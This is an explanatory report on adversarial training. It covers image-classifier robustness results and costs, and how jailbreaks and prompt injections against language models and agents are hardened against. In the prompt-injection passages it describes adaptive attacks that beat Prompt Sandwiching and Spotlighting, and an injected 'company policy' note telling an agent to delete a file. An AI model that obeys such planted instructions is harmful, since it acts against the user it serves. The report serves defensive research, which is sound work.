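# Adversarial training: how far it hardens AI systems, what it costs, and when in development to do it

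## What adversarial training is and where it fits in a model's development

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to attack. Developers look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or written on purpose to make the model fail. They pair each one with the response the model should have given and train the model on those pairs. The method grew out of research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers had found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a good classifier mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits Ian Goodfellow and co-authors with introducing adversarial training and Aleksander Mądry and co-authors with developing it further.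 Developers have since applied it to language models, where the attacks consist of words.

### The loop

In adversarial training for a classifier that tells cats from dogs, an attack program starts from a photo of a cat and searches for small changes to the pixels that make the classifier answer "dog". The developer labels the altered photo "cat", since it still shows a cat, and adds it to the training data. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, until the classifier gets the photo right. The attack program then runs again on the new weights.

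The steps are the same for a language model, but the label is the response the model should have given. If a prompt got the model to give dangerous instructions, the correct response is a refusal. If the attack was a command hidden in an email, the model should ignore it and finish what the user asked for.

Attacking the model again is the step developers are most tempted to skip, because it is slow and expensive. Without it, a model can learn to resist one set of attacks and stay just as weak against the next. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) draw this lesson from a decade of work on images. They argue that training against a fixed set of attacks, or against weak ones, fails quickly once an attacker adapts. In their view, only searching for new attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack the search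 could generate.

### The same idea as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop down as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The right-hand half defines $W$. In it, $x$ is the input, such as a picture stored as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is small when the model confidently gives the right answer and large when it gives a wrong one. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. So $W$ is the largest loss an attacker can cause on a single input with a change from $\mathcal{S}$. The symbol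 $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs and labels from $\mathcal{D}$, the population of examples the model has to deal with. The "min" over $\theta$ means choosing the weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

Ordinary training uses the same formula with $\delta$ fixed at zero. Suppose a photo has a loss of 0.1 unmodified and a loss of 4 after the worst allowed change. Ordinary training has almost no loss to reduce on that photo, while adversarial training tries to reduce the loss of 4.

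Mądry and colleagues call the attacker's half the inner problem and the developer's half the outer problem. The loop alternates between them. It finds a change to the picture that produces a high loss, then updates the weights as though the altered picture were a normal training example. Nobody computes the inner maximum exactly, but for images, a search procedure called projected gradient descent seems to come close.

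The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so an attacker can get past a trained model with a change that the developer left out. In practice, the guarantee also depends on how well the developer searched $\mathcal{S}$, and an attacker who searches harder can find a change that the developer missed.

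### Why the allowed set matters so much

For images, researchers can define $\mathcal{S}$ with a single number. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking and defending language models is making no measurable progress, gives the standard example, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so each may move by up to eight steps. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A person sees the same picture before and after the change, so the original label still applies. "Robust accuracy" can therefore be defined exactly as the share of test pictures the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the budget.

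The budget is only a convention, and real attackers have no reason to respect it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of adding optimised pixel noise, and such edits can change pixels by much more than eight steps. Mądry and colleagues themselves listed better measures of visual similarity as future work.

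Text has no equivalent of ε. Words are discrete, and the number of words changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, because adding "not" reverses a sentence while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Nasr and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can shift a language model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. A more basic problem is that someone attacking a chatbot can write anything and does not have to stay near an original text. $\mathcal{S}$ should therefore contain every possible message, and a training run can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

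The inner problem is harder for text as well. GCG, a well-known automated attack, queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to find a string of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running a search like that at every step of training would take a great deal of computation. It would also miss attacks that people find. When Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human attackers on a selection of defended systems, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. So a developer who adversarially trains a language model is using an approximate attack on an undefined set, and the formula's guarantee does not apply.

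### Two kinds of attack on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker, in this case the user, uses to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A typical jailbreak puts a request for dangerous instructions inside a spy story.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) reads them while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in an email can work as a command. An email assistant might, for example, forward private messages to the attacker. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection because it also counts a user who overrides the developer's instructions as injecting a prompt. Nasr and colleagues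 use "prompt injection" only for the third-party attack, which usefully distinguishes the two kinds of attacker.

A jailbreak normally seeks content that is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can learn to recognise the request. An injected instruction, however, may look innocent. In one successful attack by Nasr and colleagues, a note claimed that company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a certain temporary file. Deleting a file is fine if the user wants it, but this was an attack because the instruction came from someone else. A model that learned to refuse all such requests would resist the attack, but it would also refuse users' legitimate requests and be of little use as an assistant.

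### How to tell whether hardening worked

Hardening is any change, including adversarial training, that makes a system harder to attack. For language models, its effect is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. That rate means little unless the reader knows whether the attacks were static or adaptive. A static attack is prepared in advance, often against a different model, and used without adjustment. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defended model.

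Attacks that adapt to a defence can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences: Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it, and Spotlighting, which formats the prompt so that the model can tell untrusted text from trusted. The success rate of a standard set of static attacks was as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to each defence raised it above 95% for both. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step that the assistant had to complete before it could do the user's, so repeating the user's request did not help.

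A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence is weak, but a failed one shows only that these attackers could not break it with the time and computing power they had. A low success rate for static attacks is even weaker evidence of robustness, and may be almost worthless if the model has trained on similar attacks.

Utility, meaning how well the model still does its legitimate work, also matters. A chatbot that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, but it is useless. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that generating the attacks takes extra computation. They recommend measuring robustness and accuracy together, because a method that improves one but worsens the other isn't clearly better overall. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the model will be used.

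### When developers can do it

An image classifier may go through a single training run, in which case the developer chooses whether to include attacks from the start or add them later. Language models go through more stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, typically by training it to imitate good answers and then rewarding it for answers that people prefer. The developer tests and releases the model, and other companies may train it further for their own products.

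Adversarial training is awkward during pretraining because many of the failures that matter later do not exist yet. A model that only continues text does not reliably refuse requests or carry out tasks for a user, so there is less to attack. Those failures exist by post-training, when the developer is still changing the model's behaviour. Just before release, a red team (people or software attacking their own side's system to find its failures) can test something close to the finished product, including its tools, and the developer can use the findings in a last round of training. The launch date limits how many rounds there are. After release, developers can collect new attacks, train on them and ship an updated model. Attackers can use the weaker version in the meantime, and if the developer published the weights, old copies stay in circulation.

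There are arguments for doing adversarial training early in development and for doing it late. Early hardening carries over to every product built on the model, but later training can weaken it, even benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data for some ordinary purpose). Late hardening uses current attacks on the system that attackers will face, but there is less time for it, and it may have to override habits established by earlier training. Experiments are needed to tell which of these effects is larger.

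### What the official guidance recommends

Official guidance does not settle when in development to use adversarial training. NIST published the current edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, and its advice is voluntary. For classifiers and other predictive systems, they name three types of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely answer when random noise is added to the input; and formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that no allowed change to the input will alter the answer. They are more guarded about generative models. They list "adversarial training methods" against jailbreaks and similar attacks under a heading that covers both pretraining and post-training, without choosing between them. Against indirect prompt injection, they mention other kinds of training, such as teaching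 a model which sources of instructions to trust more, and add that designers may want to build applications on the assumption that injections can succeed.

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is a more practical document, written for RAND, a US nonprofit research institution. Its lifecycle part, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, has four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) and includes red-teaming and safety testing in all of them. For pretraining and fine-tuning, it recommends red-team campaigns to "test and improve model robustness". The table of controls for that phase does not name adversarial training, though it is one obvious way to improve robustness. Each table ranks controls by how much risk they might remove, and the red-team campaigns come fourth out of five, below measures such as isolating the training environment and restricting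 access to it. After release, RAND lists monitoring, input filtering and regular security assessments, and its *Baseline Security Controls* add bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks. Neither set of tables includes retraining the model on the reported jailbreaks.

Industry guidance can be more direct about using adversarial training without being more precise about when to do it. Google's Secure AI Framework assigns a control called "Adversarial Training and Testing" both to the companies that create models and to those that build on them.

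So the evidence has to come from cases, and for each case we need to know how much the hardening improved the system's resistance to attack, how much computing power, human labour and lost utility it involved, and when the developers did it. Resistance should be judged by results against adaptive attackers wherever they exist. The effect of timing is the hardest to establish, because a fair test would harden the same model at two different stages, with the same attacks and the same effort, and then test both versions against the same adaptive attacker. Few researchers have done anything like that. Much of the evidence on timing is indirect and comes from records of what attackers managed to do to systems that were hardened late or hardly at all.

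## Image classifiers: how training on worst-case inputs works and what it leaves exposed

Adversarial training is easiest to judge on image classifiers, because the set of allowed changes has an exact definition and anyone can rerun the attacks. Finding the worst allowed change usually takes a long search, although arithmetic alone is enough if the classifier is small enough.

### A classifier with two inputs

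Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive whenever the classifier is right. For the input (0.5, 0.2) with correct label +1, the score and the margin are both 0.8.

If an attacker can change each number by up to ε, the most damaging change is to lower $x_1$ by ε, which takes 2ε off the score, and raise $x_2$ by ε, which takes off another ε. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.8 − 3ε. At ε = 0.1 the margin is still 0.5 and the attack fails, but at ε = 0.3 it falls to −0.1 and the answer flips.

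The 3 is the sum of the sizes of the two weights, 2 and −1. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ and a constant $b$,

$$\text{worst-case margin} = y\,(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to explain why pictures are so easy to attack. A picture has a great many numbers in it, and the attacker can move all of them at once. CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this field, consists of tiny photos in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, and each photo is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If a linear classifier's weights were all just 0.01 in size, an attacker who moved every number by 8/255 could shift the score by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out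 and typically shift it by less than 0.02.

In the two-number example, adversarial training updates the weights using the worst input at ε = 0.3, which is (0.2, 0.5), with its label still +1. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and a learning rate of 1, a single update changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.1, −0.74). The sum of their sizes falls from 3 to 2.84, the score on the original input rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the worst-case margin rises from −0.10 to +0.05, so the attack no longer works on this input. In real training, thousands of other inputs also affect the same weights, and some of them may have needed the larger weight on $x_2$, which is one way that hardening can reduce ordinary accuracy.

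### From one step to several

A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that it is close to linear in the neighbourhood of any one picture. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Their attack moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

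This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes little compute because it calculates the gradient only once. For a linear classifier, it finds the exact worst case. The same team trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% when it could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range from black to white. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of attacked pictures wrong.

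They then trained such a network on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked pictures, making new attacks as the weights changed. Its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

That 17.9% comes from a test that used the same attack the network had trained on, so it may not hold for stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues tried a stronger one and found that when the budget is large, a network trained on single-step attacks learns to handle only the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and has no robustness to a multi-step search. When the budget is small, a single step finds nearly the same changes as a longer search because the straight-line approximation is accurate enough.

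Their replacement, projected gradient descent, takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a picture that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 (that is, 8/255). If a pixel value starts at 100, a step that would take it from 107 to 109 stops at 108.

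The training algorithm is short:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and their labels.
2. Give each picture a random change within the budget.
3. Apply the update rule seven times, leaving the weights alone.
4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 4 treats the altered picture as fixed, although the new weights may have a different worst picture. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. An update direction that reduces the loss on that picture then also reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

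A bigger worry is that the search might miss a much more damaging change. To check, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but their losses were nearly all the same. An isolated, much worse change could still exist, but the result suggests that an attacker who also relies on gradients would have trouble finding it.

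Network size also mattered. Some small networks trained this way put every picture in the same category, even though ordinary training made them decent classifiers.

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. These figures are dated, but 45.8% was a large improvement because an ordinary classifier scores about zero under attacks of this strength.

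### Defences that hid the gradient

Soon afterwards, another paper reported 80% robust accuracy for a rival defence at practically the same budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined that defence and eight others, all from papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its method held up against an attacker who knew the network's weights. Seven of the nine defences relied on what the three researchers call obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them, so the standard attacks failed to find them. The researchers designed attacks to get around this problem and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits each paper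 had set for its attacker.

The defence with the 80% figure used "thermometer encoding", which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, but a change that crosses into another level flips a digit. The encoding is therefore a step function, and its slope is zero or undefined everywhere. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient, and kept the real encoding for everything else. Accuracy with the encoding alone fell from a reported 50% to zero.

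The version that scored 80% had combined the encoding with adversarial training. Its score fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone scored in the same comparison. The combined version was trained on a weaker attack adapted to the encoding, so the network was never trained on strong ones.

Another defence resized each picture at random and padded it with blank pixels before classifying it. An attack that averaged the gradient over a sample of these random choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for all the choices as "computationally impossible".

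The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, in line with their claim. The other defence was a variant that needed less computation and generated some of its training attacks on an earlier network. When attacks were limited to changes half as large, it kept only about 15% accuracy, while the full method kept over 70%.

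Adversarial training held up because it doesn't depend on disrupting the attacker's search. An attacker can still follow the model's gradients, but doing so leads to a successful change less often.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a network's gradient is hidden. Two of them are that single-step attacks work better than multi-step ones, and that attacks computed on a different network work better than attacks computed on the network itself. The 2017 results show the opposite pattern. Accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, and it was 64.2% under seven-step attacks computed on a separately trained copy of the network, compared with 50.0% under direct ones.

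RobustBench, a public leaderboard for hardened classifiers, bases its rules on these lessons. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, must contain no randomness, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. The leaderboard tests each entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers the score if somebody finds a better attack. Weak defences were still being published in 2019 and 2020, and four from those years on the CIFAR-10 list have less than 2% accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' method, on the same list, has 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the figure they reported in 2017.

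### Failures within the budget

Surviving other people's attacks is a fairly low bar. An attacker who stayed within the rules could still make the 2017 network misclassify more than half of the test pictures, and later networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench. These are the 166 that defend against a limit on the change to each pixel value:

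| Test pictures | Largest change per value | Classifiers | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, and ImageNet has a thousand, with much larger photos. The averages understate what the best methods can do because they include old and broken defences, but the gap also appears among the methods at the top of the list.

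Perhaps the field has simply not used enough data and computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested that idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from image generators of varying quality. The team then fitted a curve to the loss:

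$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs ($\alpha$ is no longer a step size here). In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving $E$, the part of the loss that scale cannot remove.

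The curve implied that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same computing budget as one of those records and a network less than a third the size, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier record. Their largest run used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and 300 million different synthetic images. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

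Extended further, the curve levels off at around 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. The team put human performance at about the same level and estimated that matching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. That is about a billion times the computation of their best run, so the extrapolation could easily be wrong. The curve also describes only one family of networks trained in one way. The exact ceiling therefore looks much less certain than the conclusion that closing the gap with humans by scaling up this method would take far too much computation to be practical.

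The human accuracy figure of 90.46% is an average for three members of the research team, who classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong. It assumes that they would have got the other 7,371 right. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, scored 85.31% on the same task. The people did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 pictures, so the attacks had made the pictures harder to recognise.

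In photos this small, a change of 8/255 can alter how the picture looks to a person. The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed what their label said. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the attack had more or less drawn a different animal or vehicle. Counting invalid pictures as failures understates the network's performance. Excluding all 727 raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

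Three insiders are a very small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them. But people could generally still recognise the pictures in the remaining 1,902 failures, so most of the gap is real, though flaws in the benchmark explain part of it.

### Where the records stand in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks their network first. Leading scores had risen quickly before their result, from 44% for the 2017 method to about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023, helped by larger networks and, later, tens of millions of synthetic training images.

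The runner-up shows how much these scores depend on the attack used. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained network that flattens small variations in its internal signals towards their average. Added to the top network, it raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, which would be a record, and Bunzel's 2026 compilation still gives that number for the most robust model. But RobustBench also reports a stronger attack, which uses the smooth-substitute trick from 2018 and lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without the operation. On another CIFAR-10 network, the operation raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack lowered it to 68.94%. The operation seems to have made these networks harder to test without making them more robust.

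*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure that is not on the leaderboard. Its vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered pictures. The new design helped a little, and much of the rest of the gain came from longer training. The paper's larger network scored 72.17% after 2,000 rounds and 74.97% after 10,000.

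The best result is a little over one percentage point above the 2024 record, and an attacker who knows the weights can still make a leading classifier fail on about one picture in four. These results are for photos 32 pixels wide, sorted into ten categories. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the leading model at 42.66% accuracy under attack and 75.22% without an attack, while Wu and colleagues report 44.07% and 82.45%.

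Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why the gap persists. They start with random noise and adjust it until a network is more than 90% confident that it shows a cat, for example. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise. They repeat this many times to sample the images the network would confidently call a cat, then measure how many independent directions the sample varies in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it varies in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photos of one category. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any photo of a dog is close to some point in it, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it.

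Their theory predicts that more robust networks have narrower regions, and this held across the 18 networks they tested. In the most robust networks, the regions narrowed to about 250 directions, still far more than for real photos. For a few categories, the adjusted noise began to look recognisably like a dog or horse.

The pattern is a correlation, though, and the 90% confidence threshold may exaggerate it. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photos they classify correctly, so the threshold selects images that are unusually clear-cut for them. The experiment also can't show whether training a network directly to narrow the regions would make it more robust, because none of these networks had been trained that way.

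### Changes outside the budget

All of these scores apply only when the attacker obeys the limit used in training. For most of the networks above, that limit is on the largest change in any single pixel value, a measure called $\ell_\infty$. Other measures are just as reasonable, such as $\ell_1$, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, and $\ell_2$, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

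An attack can be small by one measure and large by another. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture to change by that much, for an $\ell_1$ total of about 96. If an attack instead changes only ten of the numbers by half the full range, the $\ell_1$ total is just 5, but each change is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The network has not been trained on changes like that.

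The two-number classifier shows why protection under one limit on the attacker may not carry over to another. If the limit applies to each number separately, the damage depends on the sum of the weights' sizes. If it applies to the total change, the attacker puts the whole change into the number with the largest weight, so the damage depends on that weight alone. The training step described earlier reduced the sum from 3 to 2.84 but raised the largest weight from 2 to 2.1. In that case, the higher score on the original input more than made up for the larger weight, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

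Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures. They cite Sharma and Chen's *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used $\ell_1$-based attacks against Mądry and colleagues' defence. But Mądry and colleagues found that their handwritten-digit network, trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes, stayed quite accurate under fairly large $\ell_2$ ones. The network's accuracy still dropped sharply once $\ell_\infty$ changes slightly exceeded the limit used in training.

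Rotating a photo by a few degrees is an even more ordinary change. Where a dark edge moves across a light background, a pixel value might jump from 30 to 200, far beyond the permitted eight steps, although the photo still shows the same thing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art models are vulnerable to rotations and to shifts of the whole picture, but doesn't say whether those models had adversarial training. A sticker or printed patch also falls outside the limit, because it replaces some pixels entirely. A high score on RobustBench's main list is therefore no evidence of safety against patches, though this doesn't show how often a patch attack would work.

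*Auto-ART* (2026) describes MultiRobustBench, the broadest test of mixed attacks, in which Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each against 16 models. In the worst case across attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. How alarming this is depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, since a large enough change to an image will defeat any classifier, and people too.

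## Image classifiers: the cost of robustness and how late training can begin

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training goes into making the attacks. For an ordinary update, the computer runs a batch of pictures forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward to get the gradient. Each step of projected gradient descent needs a forward and backward pass of its own. With $K$ attack steps, an update takes $K$ passes to build the attack and one more to adjust the weights:

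$$\frac{\text{cost of an adversarial update}}{\text{cost of an ordinary update}} \approx K + 1$$

With $K = 10$, each update takes 11 passes instead of one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch (a single run through all of them) takes 391 updates in batches of 128. Over 155 epochs, ordinary training needs about 61,000 passes and adversarial training about 667,000.

Gupta, Dube and Verma timed training with these settings in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020). A large network took 2.2 hours to train normally and 14.7 hours adversarially, or 6.7 times as long. A smaller one took 6.2 times as long. The formula probably overestimates the slowdown because it assumes that all passes take the same time. An attack step needs only the gradient for the picture, while an ordinary update also needs one for every weight.

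### Cheaper attacks and a sudden collapse

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation adversarial training needs by using the gradients from each backward pass to update both the model's weights and the attack. The method trains on each batch several times in a row and uses proportionally fewer epochs, so the total number of passes stays the same as in ordinary training.

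With eight repeats per batch, a CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with seven attack steps. It classified 46.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the network trained with seven attack steps, but was about one point less accurate than that network on unaltered pictures.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with the single-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had found too weak for training. They started each attack from a random point within the budget of 8/255, took one step of 10/255 and clipped the result to the budget. Their network reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card. The 2017 code from Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

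Most of that saving came from the smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and shorter learning-rate schedule that Wong and colleagues used alongside the single-step attack. With the same changes, seven-step training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack itself cut training time by a factor of less than three. Seven-step training reached 50.7% when run for 69 minutes, whereas the best single-step result was 46.1%, in 12 minutes.

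Single-step training can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, the network still got 86% of unaltered pictures right, but its accuracy under a multi-step attack was zero. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens abruptly, partway through a run that had been going well.

A developer who tests only with the training attack could mistake the collapse for progress. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report in *SORA* that accuracy against single-step attacks rises sharply during the collapse, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered pictures. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with single steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but fell sharply at 2/255. The network had learned the right answer at the points where the training attacks landed, but it still made errors between those points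 and the original picture.

As a warning sign, they compare the gradient at the start of the attack step with the gradient at its end. Training computes both anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. In one run, the two began to diverge about 50 batches before robust accuracy visibly fell. To prevent the collapse, they pick step sizes at random and use smaller ones when the gradients diverge. This worked in all their experiments with the same settings, which matters because retuning for every dataset would use up the time saved.

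### The cost in data and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training needs more data as well as more computation, because the network has to learn the right answer for a whole region around each photo. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) cites evidence from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher on the training photos than on the test photos. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust classification requires more examples in an artificial problem with two classes of random points.

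The extra images don't need human labels. Researchers can label them with an existing classifier or create them with an image generator, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for their 2024 record. This makes data cheaper to collect, but researchers must still attack every extra image during training.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, seven-step training reduced it from 95.0% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.8% to 59.9% on CIFAR-100. They call the trade-off fundamental and cite a 2018 paper by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* uses an invented classification problem to argue that some of the loss is unavoidable.

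For example, suppose a classifier must label each input +1 or −1. One number in the input, the strong clue, equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 10,000 numbers are weak clues. Each is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.03 if the label is +1 and on −0.03 if it is −1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

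An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 moves the centre of the weak clues from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can get the best of both. The attack makes the weak clues contradict the strong one, and the result looks exactly like the natural 5% of inputs on which the strong clue is wrong. To get those natural inputs right, the classifier has to side with the weak clues, but to resist the attack it has to side with the strong one. If $p$ is the reliability of the strong clue and $\delta$ is the error rate without an attack, then

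$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

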